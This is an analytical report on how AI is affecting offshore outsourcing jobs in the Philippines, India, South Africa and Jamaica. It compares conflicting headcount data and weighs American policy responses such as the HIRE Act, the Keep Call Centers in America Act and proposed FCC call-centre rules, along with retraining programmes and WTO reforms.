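Most offshore workers are employed by a supplier or a captive centre in a country such as India or the Philippines. The freelance studies leave them out, and the Copilot study covers only some of the captive centres. For the rest there are headcounts, which can't by themselves show what AI caused because they have no comparison group. The headcounts also seem to contradict each other. Revelio Labs, whose online-profile data Raymond and Dillon used, finds fewer call-centre workers worldwide than in 2023, while the Philippine industry reports another year of growth.

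### Two counts of call-centre work

Global call-centre headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings of year-on-year change, which go back to 2009, only the latest eight show a fall, and the most recent fall is the steepest. The decline started in high-income countries.

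The decline is about 2% a year, which is small for an industry with such high turnover. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), an American trade magazine, reports staff turnover of 30 to 45% a year in US contact centres. At that rate, an employer could shrink by 2% a year just by leaving about one vacancy in twenty unfilled.

Few call-centre workers who leave find better-paid jobs. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, 10.8% of those who left went into technical support, customer success (looking after existing business clients), or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

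The Philippines' contact-centre association reported that the industry had 1.68 million full-time staff in 2025, up about 60,000, or 4%, from 1.62 million (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). It expects about 1.73 million in 2026.

| | Revelio Labs | Philippine association |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | People in call-centre jobs | All staff in contact centres and business processes, including accounting and HR |
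| Where | Worldwide, including rich countries | Philippines |
| Latest figure | About mid-2026 | 2025 |

Geography explains much of the gap. The research firm Cavell estimates that there were 15.3 million contact-centre agents worldwide in 2025 (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*), so the Philippines has roughly a tenth of them. If Philippine headcount grew by 10% after 2023 and headcount elsewhere fell by 7%, the world total would fall by 5.3%.

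Another of Revelio's findings is harder to reconcile with the Philippine figures, which show growth of 4%. Before ChatGPT, call-centre headcount in middle-income countries grew in step with other office work, but it has since stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing. Perhaps other middle-income countries did worse than the Philippines, or Philippine back-office teams grew while phone teams didn't. The data could also be at fault. Online profiles cover poorer countries less well, and people who lose a job may be slow to update them. The Philippine association represents the employers, and its president used the figures to argue against the idea that AI displaces jobs.

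### The Philippine slowdown

Employment in the Philippine outsourcing industry is still growing, but more slowly. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* puts employment growth at 8.2% in 2023. By 2025 it was 3.7%, and industry forecasts for 2026 range from 2.6% to 3.7%. In July 2026 the industry association IBPAP cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million jobs to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million.

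The Straits Times points out that the old target had become unrealistic regardless of AI, since reaching it from 2025 would have taken growth of 9.6% a year. The top of the new range requires about 4% a year, close to the latest actual growth rate. The bottom of the range is more worrying because it is below the industry's current employment. If employment ends 2026 near the forecast of 1.96 million, a fall to 1.85 million would mean losing about 110,000 jobs in two years.

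IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, blamed AI adoption, changing buyer behaviour and more competition from other countries. Nearshore Americas reads the new targets as a sign of growth without jobs, as suppliers automate and clients pay for results instead of hours. IBPAP's own numbers don't really fit that reading:

| | Revenue | Jobs | Revenue per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, 2025 | $40.3 billion | 1.89 million | $21,300 |
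| Old target for 2028 | $59 billion | 2.5 million | $23,600 |
| New target, best case | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
| New target, worst case | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |

IBPAP expects each job to bring in the same amount of money as in its old plan, or slightly less. If it had concluded that fewer people could now do the same work, it would expect each job to bring in more. IBPAP is therefore forecasting a smaller industry, not a more automated one. AI could still be the reason, either because clients automate work before it reaches Manila or because competition from AI pushes prices down, but so could a shift of contracts to India or South Africa.

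Philippine headcounts may also miss some job losses, because employers there can put staff on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work without ending their employment. Nearshore Americas reports that Wipro put about 400 people in Cebu on this status in late 2025, citing poor performance, and that the American outsourcing company TTEC allegedly put at least 1,500 on it. Former TTEC staff complained to the labour department that they had lost their jobs after the telecoms company Verizon ended its contract. These cases add up to only about 0.1% of the industry's workforce, but if a large client left, the job losses could take six months to appear in the employment figures.

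### India's big suppliers

In the nine months from April to December 2025, India's five largest IT services companies added a total of 17 employees. A year earlier they had added 17,764, according to People Matters' *TCS to Wipro*.

According to Visit in Rajasthan's *Tech wreck*, apparently a reposted newspaper report, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of the five companies, lost 25,816 employees, while Infosys, Wipro, HCLTech and Tech Mahindra together gained 25,833. The result was a net gain of 17, though part of the four companies' growth came from acquisitions. SightsIn Plus' *IT Hiring Holds Up in FY26 Despite TCS Job Cuts* (2026) covers six companies and reports a net loss of under 1,500, which is also very small for companies that employ well over a million people.

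TCS announced that it would cut 2% of its staff, or just over 12,000 people, mostly in middle and senior grades. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) puts the eventual number at nearly 20,000, which was unprecedented for the company. The cuts are still small compared with ordinary turnover, since about 80,000 people leave TCS every year at its attrition rate of 13.3%.

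Hiring then recovered. The same five companies added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025. TCS accounted for 13,537 of them and had 598,056 employees by the end of September (Dhruvaraj, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, 2026). That is still more than 9,000 below its March 2025 level. HCLTech's headcount reached a record 230,339 (IANS, *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters*, 2026). Infosys had only 551 more people than a year earlier, and Wipro shrank.

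The recovery was concentrated in entry-level hiring. TCS took on about 24,000 "freshers" (new graduates) in those six months, Infosys 8,000, HCLTech about 7,200 and Wipro 1,000. These four companies hired about 40,000 graduates in total, while staff at all five companies grew by 16,000, so departures must have exceeded experienced hires by at least 24,000.

Neeti Sharma, who runs the recruitment firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that layoffs in India are outpacing replacement hiring for people with five to 12 years' experience. They work in application maintenance, manual testing, infrastructure support and first-line technical support. Raymond and Dillon found nearly the reverse at companies that bought Copilot, which kept hiring experienced engineers and took on fewer beginners. Cost may explain why Indian suppliers favour graduates. They need many workers on a fixed budget,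 graduates are the cheapest people they can put on a project, and AI assistants seem to help beginners most. Wipro is an exception. It has hired few graduates so far this year, though it plans to catch up to last year's 7,500.

The five companies are also only part of India's industry. Outlook Business' *Indian Tech Industry Revenues to Grow 6.1% to $315 Bn in FY26* reports that Nasscom's count of the industry's workforce rose by about 135,000 to 5.95 million in the year to March 2026. Headcount at the five biggest suppliers was flat for most of that year, so nearly all the growth must have come from elsewhere. Nasscom names captive centres and engineering work as the main sources.

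India's call centres and back offices look weaker than its software companies. They employ about 1.65 million people, according to Asia News Network's *Meet the AI chatbots replacing India’s call-centre workers* (2025), which carries a Reuters investigation. Gulf News' *AI agents take over India’s BPOs*, which draws on the same investigation, says the sector used to add tens of thousands of workers but hiring has since slumped.

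### South Africa and Jamaica

South Africa's outsourcing industry added 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in the 2025/26 financial year, its best result since 2018. *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that young people hold about nine in ten of these jobs and that 60% of the workforce serves British clients. Cape Town alone has about 70,000 people serving foreign clients.

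Whitehead (2026), in *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer*, describes AI taking over routine calls and leaving agents with problems that take longer to solve. This helps explain how a call centre can automate many of its calls and still need most of its staff. For example, if 60 of every 100 calls are easy and last five minutes, and the other 40 last 15 minutes, the easy calls take 300 minutes and the hard ones 600. If AI answers all the easy calls, agents lose 60% of their calls but only a third of their call time.

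Jamaica's outsourcing employment fell from 60,000 to about 40,000 in two years, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). Yoni Epstein, the president of the industry association, ruled out AI as a cause and blamed low productivity, a shortage of workers and Hurricane Melissa in October 2025. His predecessor said that large global companies had moved work to countries with better incentives.

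Epstein also runs one of Jamaica's largest outsourcing companies and is trying to win clients back, so he has reason to prefer causes that the industry can fix. Earnings fell by only 10%, to about $900 million in 2025. The lost jobs may have been those that brought in the least money, as one would expect if AI took the simplest calls, but the earnings figure may also cover a period before many of the losses. Relocation probably explains much of the job loss, since outsourcing was growing in South Africa and the Philippines at the time.

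### Does cheaper service raise demand?

Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers* that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks the Philippine industry is growing because of AI. His argument is a version of the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal, because cheaper power was worth using for more things. Slok argues that AI likewise makes each customer contact cheaper and "companies are buying more of it, not less", answering more questions, opening new channels and entering markets that weren't worth serving before.

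He says that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, it would show up first in the Philippines and India. He reports that Philippine call-centre employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025, nearly doubling to 2 million. Between 2021 and July 2026, by his figures, unemployment fell from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from about 7% to 6% in India.

Outsourcing job losses probably wouldn't show up in the hubs' unemployment rates. Losing a tenth of Philippine outsourcing jobs would add only about 0.4 points, even if none of the workers found another job. The same loss in India's technology workforce would add about 0.1 points, because that workforce is little more than 1% of a labour force of around half a billion. The starting rates for both countries are also from 2021, during the pandemic. And many people in poor countries can't afford to be unemployed, so they take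 informal work and aren't counted in the rate.

National unemployment rates are a poor guide to how the outsourcing industry is doing, as South Africa and Jamaica show. South African unemployment rose to 33.7% in the third quarter of 2026, after the outsourcing industry's best year since 2018. Jamaica lost a third of its outsourcing jobs while unemployment was so low that the industry complained of a shortage of workers.

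The employment figures are better evidence, but Slok's 2 million is a rounded total for the whole Philippine industry, including software. Most of the ten years also came before ChatGPT's release. Since then, growth has fallen by more than half, although cheaper service should have sped it up.

Slok's mechanism also has to meet the volume condition, which is that work must grow at least as fast as output per worker. Suppose every Philippine contact centre had become 15% more productive in 2025, the gain found in the best-known study of AI in customer support. To employ 4% more people as well, the centres would have needed about 20% more work that year. Their revenue rose by 6.9%, so the price of each contact would have had to fall by about 10%. That could have happened, but Slok offers no data on prices or volumes. Alternatively, the actual productivity gains may have been much smaller than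 15%.

Customer service volume is certainly growing to some extent. In Gartner's *Survey Finds Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction* (2025), 55% of 321 service managers said they were handling more customers with a stable number of staff, and 20% had cut staff because of AI. This supports the first half of Slok's argument, that companies want more service, but most of these companies got it without hiring. Similarly, Cavell forecasts that the number of agents worldwide will grow to 16.8 million by 2029, but estimates that there would be 1.9 million more without automation.

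Revelio's figures are a bigger problem for the Jevons argument because they show the number of call-centre workers falling worldwide. The Philippines could still be growing by taking work from other countries. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who thinks AI may be making labour easier to trade across borders by removing language barriers, and cites earlier research that found automatic translation on eBay raised exports by 17.5%. That would fit the forecast of more offshoring, which doesn't require companies to buy more service in total.

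### Other reasons for slower hiring

AI is only one of several explanations for the slowdown in the hubs, and it does not fit the timing in India well. The five big suppliers lost staff for seven quarters in a row up to mid-2024, according to the Indian credit-rating agency ICRA. The losses therefore began in the last quarter of 2022, when OpenAI had only just released ChatGPT and no client could have reorganised its work around it. The companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, when clients were rushing to move online, and were then left with too many people.

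Demand then weakened. Higher interest rates make clients postpone projects that take years to pay off, such as replacing a bank's core software. The US and Europe provide 80 to 90% of the Indian industry's revenue, and in February 2026 ICRA's *Indian IT Services Industry* (2026) forecast that revenue would grow by only 2 to 3% in the year to March 2026. Among the big suppliers, revenue in the latest quarter grew by 0.5% at TCS and not at all at Wipro, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026).

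Observers disagree about whether AI has broken the link between revenue and staff numbers at these companies. Zerodha, an Indian stockbroker, has collected remarks from earnings calls in which the companies' managers say the two no longer move together. Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight calls the relationship "largely still linear" and expects staff to grow by 3 to 4% and revenue by 2 to 4%. If he is right, slow sales are enough to explain slow hiring, though AI may be partly why sales are slow. Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, partly blames weak hiring on the rising cost of AI and data centres in Entrepreneur India's *From TCS to TechM, Headcount Declines Echo Vembu’s IT Hiring Concerns*. Those costs can reduce hiring budgets even where AI replaces nobody.

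Interest rates explain changes in call-centre employment less well than changes in software employment, because customers still call about lost cards when their bank postpones a software project.

Jobs at outsourcing suppliers can fall without the country losing jobs, because some of the work moves to captive centres. If an American bank moves a team of 500 from Infosys to its own office in Hyderabad, Infosys shrinks by 500 but employment in India stays the same. Nearshore Americas reports that captive centres have also created more than 20,000 jobs in the Philippines. But captive centres cut jobs too. Oracle, the American software company, cut 12,000 jobs in India in April 2026 while spending more on AI, according to *AI冲击亚洲外包产业* (黄, 2026), a Chinese news article on the Asian outsourcing industry.

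American policy affects both hubs. Proposals to restrict foreign call centres already worry Philippine executives, according to The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026), and may lead clients to put off expanding there before any rule takes effect. Tougher visa rules have pushed Indian suppliers to use more part-time local staff in the US, Business Standard reports. TCS said it was also using more subcontractors in India, and not only because of visa costs. Subcontractors don't count as employees, so the headcounts understate how much labour the company uses.

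### The three forecasts by occupation

| Work | In rich countries | In the hubs | Forecast favoured so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and chat support | US jobs down 3.7% since 2023 | Up 4% in the Philippines in 2025, growing in South Africa, down a third in Jamaica | High-wage-first |
| Data entry and claims | No separate count | Reports of much smaller teams | Offshore-first, on thin evidence |
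| Software and IT services | Fewer junior hires at Copilot buyers | Large Indian suppliers flat in 2025, growing in 2026 | None |

In phone and chat support, onshore workers have lost jobs first. The US had 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023 and has 2,753,000 now, according to official figures cited in Contact Center Pipeline. A consultancy argues in the same publication that the true fall is closer to 10%. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that advertised vacancies for these jobs are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, although US vacancies overall are above theirs. Outlook Business reports that Microsoft, Uber and Commonwealth Bank of Australia have cut support jobs while adopting AI.

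Ordinary offshoring without AI would also produce fewer agents in the US and more in Manila. The forecast that AI will increase offshoring holds only if AI speeds up this shift. South Africa's strong year fits that forecast, but the slowdown in the Philippines doesn't. Workers in high-wage countries may also lose jobs only shortly before those in middle-income countries, since call-centre employment there already no longer keeps pace with other office work.

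The evidence on data entry and insurance claims is only anecdotal. Sharma says that two or three people with an AI agent may now do the data entry of a team of ten, and that AI can cut the time spent on a claim by half or more. Her estimates imply a review share of 0.2 to 0.3 for data entry and up to 0.5 for claims. An insurer that had sent all of this work to Manila would cut jobs there. But the Philippine figures combine claims and data-entry staff with phone agents, so growth in the rest of the industry could hide a fall of that size among a few tens of thousands of clerks.

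Sharma estimates that hiring in India for AI, cloud, security and specialised engineering roles is growing by about 16% a year, while IT hiring overall is down 3%. Testing and maintenance jobs are shrinking, and the offshore-first forecast may prove right for these jobs because Western companies have been sending this work to India for decades, so many of the testers AI could replace are already there.

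## Political responses in client countries and outsourcing hubs

Governments can influence which workers AI displaces first by taxing offshore work, restricting it, or helping people who lose their jobs. American politicians have argued about all three since offshoring became an issue in the 2004 presidential election.

### The American dispute of 2004

One paragraph of the White House's annual *Economic Report of the President*, published in February 2004, argued that when a service is cheaper to produce abroad, it makes more sense to import it. N. Gregory Mankiw, chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told reporters that outsourcing was "probably a plus for the economy in the long run". He added that trade always hurts some workers and that they would need help finding new jobs.

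*The Politics and Economics of Offshore Outsourcing* (Mankiw and Swagel, 2005) gives an inside account of what followed, since Phillip Swagel was the council's chief of staff. Reporters from the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal complained that the press conference had produced no news. The next day the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Bush Supports Shift of Jobs Overseas", and Senator John Kerry, soon to be the Democratic candidate, accused the White House of wanting to export jobs. A Republican congressman called for Mankiw to resign, and Dennis Hastert, the Republican Speaker of the House, said Mankiw's ideas had "failed a basic test of real economics".

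Four large newspapers mentioned outsourcing more than 1,000 times that year, compared with fewer than 300 times in each of the previous two. Mankiw and Swagel trace the anger to a weak job market. The US had lost about two million jobs in little more than a year after February 2001, but they conclude that offshoring had very little to do with those losses. Both men had worked for the president under attack, so their account of the politics is partisan. However, Blinder, who was far more worried about the future of offshoring, also thought that few service jobs had left by then.

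American companies owed 35% tax on their worldwide profits but could postpone the tax on foreign earnings until they brought the money home. Kerry proposed ending that delay for profits on goods made in one country and sold in another. Mankiw and Swagel object that American companies would have paid more tax than their foreign rivals, and that the change would not have affected the nearly 65% of these companies' foreign affiliates' output that was sold where it was made. The proposal would also have had little effect on an insurer that hired an independent Philippine supplier to handle claims, because the insurer would save on wages and earn no foreign profit to postpone tax on.

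The tax law that Congress passed in 2004 ended an export subsidy that the World Trade Organization (WTO) had ruled against, and gave manufacturers a lower tax rate. It did not address imported services. President Obama later revived a proposal to end tax breaks on foreign profits. Macmillan's *The Politics and Future of Offshoring*, a set of textbook notes, gives the economist Matthew Slaughter's reply that American multinationals create many jobs at home. In 2017, Congress largely ended the postponement of tax on foreign profits and cut the corporate tax rate to 21%.

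Other laws were narrower. From 2005, New Jersey required contractors to do the state's service work inside the United States. In 2010, Congress raised visa fees for companies that staffed their American offices mostly with foreign workers on temporary visas, including the big Indian suppliers. Private companies could still buy services abroad.

### Help for workers who lost jobs to trade

Mankiw and Swagel thought the government should help displaced workers without restricting trade. They cite McKinsey's estimate that each dollar spent on offshoring raised American income by a net 12 to 14 cents, which is enough in principle to compensate those who lose from it. The US already had a program for this, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which dates from 1962 and paid for retraining and longer unemployment benefits.

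In 2004 the US Trade Adjustment Assistance program covered only people who had made an "article", so the Labor Department usually turned away programmers and call-centre staff. A majority of senators voted that May to include service workers, but the amendment failed because it needed 60 votes. Congress finally included them in 2009, then removed and restored them more than once. They were covered in 2020, so EmblemHealth's claims staff could qualify. In July 2022 Congress let the program's authority to accept new groups of workers expire. A clerk who lost her job to AI would never have qualified, because the law covered only job losses caused by foreign trade.

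The two best-known evaluations of the scheme reached different conclusions. Peter Schochet and colleagues at the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar people claiming ordinary unemployment benefits. Participants worked and earned less over four years, partly because they spent time in training. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Benjamin Hyman used the fact that some government investigators approved more applications than others. Groups of workers were assigned to investigators almost at random, so he could compare similar workers who did and did not get in. Those who got in earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end.

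Hyman's comparison deserves more weight because it uses chance assignment. People who sign up for a long retraining programme may have worse prospects than other unemployed people in ways that Schochet and colleagues couldn't observe, and chance assignment removes most of that problem. The gain still faded, which is a warning for anyone retraining workers displaced by AI, because new skills may lose their value faster now.

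The scheme also offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over. If they took a lower-paid job, the government paid half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. A bookkeeper whose pay fell from $50,000 to $42,500, the 15% loss that Liu and Trefler found for such moves, would have received $3,750 a year. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age cutoff and found that eligible workers returned to work sooner, that they earned more over the following years, and that the policy paid for itself.

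Newer proposals no longer require that trade caused the job loss. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), put forward in July, would create a national board to support worker training in response to AI.

### Current American bills and rules

Two Senate bills and a set of proposed regulations now target offshore services directly.

| Measure | Main effect | Status |
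|---|---|---|
| HIRE Act (S. 2976) | Taxes payments to foreign suppliers at 25% and ends the tax deduction for them | With the Senate Finance Committee since October 2025 |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act (S. 2495) | Takes federal grants and loans away from employers that move call centres abroad | With the Senate Commerce Committee since July 2025 |
| FCC proposals | Limit the share of calls that phone, cable and internet companies handle abroad | Proposed in March 2026; comments closed on 22 June |

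Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

U.S. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, introduced the *Halting International Relocation of Employment Act*, or HIRE Act, in 2025. It would tax any business payment made after 2025 to a foreign person or company for work that benefits American consumers "directly or indirectly". The revenue would fund retraining, apprenticeships and grants to states.

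On 16 September 2025, Moreno tried to pass the bill without a vote, a procedure that any one senator can block. His office blamed Democrats in a press release, *Moreno Bill to Crackdown on Foreign Outsourcing Blocked by Senate Democrats* (2025). But Leddy, in *Outsourcing Bill Catches Tax Community's Attention*, reports that Jacky Rosen, the Democrat who objected, wanted a committee to review the bill and told Moreno, "I am with you." In August 2026 the bill still had no cosponsors and no recorded votes, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, and the accounting firm EisnerAmper notes that it has no companion in the House.

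The HIRE Act would be hard to apply. BDO's *HIRE Act Would Impose Excise Tax on Outsourcing Payments* points out that the bill doesn't define when a service benefits American consumers. An Indian engineer who maintains a bank's payroll software helps the bank's customers only indirectly, and the bank would have to decide whether to pay tax on that work. Alan Cole of the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, told Leddy that tracing such work is often impossible.

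The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) is sponsored by Democrat Ruben Gallego and Republican Jim Justice. An employer would have to give the Labor Department 120 days' notice before moving at least 30% of a call centre's work abroad, or pay up to $10,000 for each day of violation. The department would put the employer on a public list for up to five years, during which it could not get federal grants or guaranteed loans. An employer that already had a grant would pay back 8.3% of it each month, or nearly all of it in a year. Federal contractors would have to keep their call-centre work in the United States.

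The bill would also give callers the right to know where an agent is and whether they are talking to AI, and to ask for a human in the United States. *Gallego, Justice Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from Senator Ruben Gallego's office, presents it as protection against both offshoring and AI, but the penalties apply only to offshoring, so a company that replaced its Ohio call centre with an AI agent would not go on the list. LegiPlex's bill tracker entry, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), shows no progress beyond committee referral by June 2026.

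The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone and cable companies, can act without Congress. The FCC asks in *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026) whether companies should handle no more than 30% of customer calls abroad. Callers could ask for a transfer to an American agent and would wait no longer than if they had reached one directly. Foreign staff would need to be proficient in "American Standard English". Calls involving passwords, social security numbers or bank details would have to stay in the US and would not count towards the 30%. A broadband company's price label would also show the share of its calls that Americans answer.

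The FCC's commissioners voted unanimously to seek comments, and they could adopt the rules later in 2026, according to Smart Customer Service's *FCC Advances Contact Center Onshoring Initiative*. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, Carr (2026) wrote, "It is time for this offshoring to end." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied that the law the FCC relies on deals with abuses like price-gouging and gives the agency no power over how companies staff their call centres. Even if the rules survive that argument, they would cover phone, cable and internet companies, but not the banks, insurers and retailers that also buy support from Manila.

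### What a 25% tax would change

A company that pays a foreign supplier $100 can currently deduct the payment from its taxable profit. At the 21% corporate rate, this saves it $21, so the payment really costs $79. Under the HIRE Act the company would lose the deduction and pay $25 on top:

$100 + $25 = $125

Leddy quotes a tax specialist who adds 25% and 21% to get a 46% tax rate. That figure is the extra cost as a share of the payment. The increase over what the company pays today is 58%, from $79 to $125 on a $100 payment.

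The illustrative cost example from the economic models shows what this would do to an hour's work. Onshore wages and fees to an American AI supplier remain deductible, so the company pays 79% of them. The table treats the whole price of offshore work, including coordination, as a payment abroad:

| Cost of one hour's work after tax (illustrative) | Well-specified, now | Well-specified, HIRE Act | Needs context, now | Needs context, HIRE Act |
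|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore worker | $23.70 | $23.70 | $23.70 | $23.70 |
| Offshore worker | $9.48 | $15.00 | $18.96 | $30.00 |
| AI with onshore reviewer | $5.53 | $5.53 | $12.64 | $12.64 |
| AI with offshore reviewer | $2.69 | $3.79 | $10.27 | $15.79 |

Before AI, the tax would have brought some work back onshore. For work that needs context, an onshore worker would have cost $23.70 and an offshore worker $30. With AI available, the onshore worker is never the cheapest choice. Raising the rate wouldn't change this, because a company that uses American AI and American reviewers makes no payments abroad to tax.

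The tax does move the reviewer to the United States in work that needs context. AI with an onshore reviewer would cost $12.64 an hour, against $15.79 with an offshore one, so each 100 hours of work would support 50 hours of review in the United States. This result is fragile because part of the coordination cost is the time of the client's own American staff, whose pay would stay deductible. If the entire coordination cost were their time, AI with an offshore reviewer would cost $12.11 an hour, and the reviewer would stay abroad.

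For well-specified work, the HIRE Act would mainly speed up automation in the hubs. Replacing an offshore worker with AI and an offshore reviewer saves $6.79 an hour now and would save $11.21 under the Act, about 65% more. The bill would therefore strengthen the forecast that AI will replace offshore workers first, while creating few American jobs in claims processing or data entry.

The tax would also bring in less money for the retraining fund as AI spread. A client that buys 100 hours of well-specified work for $1,200 would owe $300 in tax. If it switched to AI and bought only 20 hours of review for $240, it would owe $60. Bloomberg Government's *Week in Insights* (2025) describes the tax as effectively a tariff on services and warns that it would raise the cost of information technology, since there is no ready supply of trained Americans to take over the work.

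The FCC's proposed cap would also strengthen the incentive to automate. If a phone company that now sends all its well-specified support abroad had to bring 70% of it home, its average cost before tax would rise from $12 to $24.60 an hour. With AI, and the same 70–30 split for reviewers, it would pay $5.92. The saving from automating would rise from $8.60 to $18.68 an hour. The FCC could prevent this only by limiting AI as well, but its proposed cap counts calls at foreign call centres.

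### Why hub workers have little say

American workers who lose their jobs can vote for politicians who promise to do something about it. John Kerry's 2004 campaign ran advertisements about offshoring in Ohio because the state could decide the election. A claims clerk in Manila whose American client replaces her with AI can't vote in U.S. elections, and the Philippine government can't tax the client's savings or set conditions on its contract with an AI company.

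Offshoring at least gave hub workers powerful allies. Companies that bought services abroad defended the trade in Washington, and in 2004 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, developed a strategy for doing so. Mankiw and Swagel describe its advice to attack "isolationism" rather than "protectionism", which contains the word "protect" and sounds reassuring. The Chamber of Commerce's objection to the FCC's plan likewise helps Philippine call centres. But these companies want to be free to replace the people they hire abroad as well as to hire them, so they have no reason to defend Filipino agents against AI.

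The hub also loses export income and government revenue. In the cost example, a client that used to pay the hub $1,200 for 100 hours of claims work now pays $240 for review and $100 for AI, and saves $860. The hub's export income from that work falls by 80%. Its government collects less income tax and fewer social insurance contributions just as more people need help, and other governments collect most of any tax on the AI supplier's profit or the client's increased profit.

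India has more bargaining power because American technology companies want its customers. Even so, it abolished its special levy on foreign digital advertising in April 2025, during trade negotiations with the United States. Either hub could complain to the WTO that an American tax or cap on foreign services breaks US commitments. But the WTO's appeal court has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, so the losing country can block a ruling by appealing.

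### What India and the Philippines are doing

The Star reported that by June 2026 both countries were preparing to fight the American plans. If they succeed, they will keep the market open to their workers, but clients could still give the same work to AI.

The domestic policies of outsourcing hubs put more emphasis on skills. Nasscom and the Indian government jointly run FutureSkills Prime, an online programme that teaches technology workers subjects such as AI and cybersecurity. In 2024 India also approved a national AI programme worth about $1.25 billion, which covers computing capacity as well as training. In October 2025 NITI Aayog estimated that jobs in Indian technology services could fall from at least 7.5 million to about 6 million by 2031, or grow by up to 4 million if the country trained people quickly enough. That range is too wide to be much use for planning, and the higher figure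 assumes that the new work will exist.

The Philippines has also tried to make outsourcing cheaper. A 2024 law, CREATE MORE, cut the corporate tax rate for many registered exporters to 20% and let up to half of their staff work from home. The law could help keep contracts in the country if an AI agent and a Filipino agent cost nearly the same, as they might for difficult calls. It can't do much for well-specified work, where the cost gap in the example was $8.60 an hour. Lower taxes also leave the government with less money for displaced workers.

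*How Generative AI Is Changing the Global South's IT Services Sector*, a 2024 report from ITIF, a pro-technology think tank in Washington, warned that the hubs' policies might not be enough. It recommended more digital training, wider use of AI across the economy and free trade in digital services. Free digital trade helps a Manila call centre sell to Americans, but it also lets American AI companies sell to the call centre's clients and to local firms.

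Philippine labour law already covers dismissals caused by automation. An employer that dismisses people because it has installed "labor-saving devices" must give 30 days' notice and pay at least one month's salary for each year of service, compared with half a month for each year if it cuts staff to prevent losses. An agent with six years' service would get six months' pay if her own employer replaced her with software, but only three if the client bought the software and the call centre then cut staff to avoid losses. Floating status can postpone either payment for six months. A government that wanted to protect outsourcing workers from AI could start by closing the gap between the two severance rates, although higher severance costs would also make suppliers slower to hire.

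India's Industrial Relations Code, which took effect in November 2025, requires employers to pay 15 days' wages into a reskilling fund for each worker they lay off. The fund passes the money on to the worker, but 15 days' pay covers very little training. The code's definition of a worker excludes managers and better-paid supervisors, so many of the middle and senior staff whom TCS cut would probably not benefit.

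### How much retraining can do

In 2017 David McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, reviewed evaluations of vocational training in poorer countries and found that fewer than three of every 100 people offered a course got a job they would not have found otherwise. At that rate, if the Philippines lost a tenth of its outsourcing jobs, about 190,000, and offered training to all those workers, fewer than 5,700 of them would find work as a result. That estimate is probably too low for call-centre staff, who have better education and more work experience than the typical trainee in those studies.

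Training works better when employers help to design it. Lawrence Katz and colleagues studied four American programmes that screened applicants, taught skills for a particular industry and had links to employers with vacancies. Participants earned 14 to 39% more than similar applicants in the year after finishing. These programmes depend on employers having vacancies, the hardest condition for a hub to meet. Hiring in India for AI, cloud and security roles is growing, but a city that loses thousands of phone agents in a year would need thousands of openings nearby.

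Workers also have to pick skills that will last. The freelancers in Betai and Chen's study often moved to skills more exposed to AI, and a government choosing courses could make the same mistake on a larger scale. Wage insurance avoids this problem because it pays people to take whatever jobs exist, but it requires records of past pay, which informal workers don't have.

### Proposals that cross borders

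Since neither country can achieve the gains alone, some proposals would change international rules. Tsai-fang Chen, a professor of trade law in Taiwan, wants to change WTO rules. Chen's *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* (2025) argues that governments will respond to job losses with import limits and subsidies anyway, and that current rules forbid many of these measures or leave their legality unclear.

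Chen proposes letting governments treat AI that replaces workers differently from AI that assists them. Governments could also temporarily limit imports under a new safeguard when AI causes job losses across several industries. Existing safeguards for goods apply one product at a time, which doesn't suit a technology that affects banking, retail and media together. Chen would restrict subsidies that speed up the replacement of workers but allow those that help badly affected industries adjust.

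However, a safeguard restricts imports, so it would not help a claims clerk in Manila. If an American insurer replaces her with American AI, nothing enters the Philippines for its government to restrict. The proposal could protect a Manila bank teller whose employer wants to buy foreign AI, so it suits a hub's domestic industries better than its outsourcing industry. It would also be difficult to separate AI that assists workers from AI that replaces them. The same language model can suggest answers to a support agent one month and handle the whole call the next, and a government that wanted to protect a favoured local company could classify a rival's product as the harmful kind.

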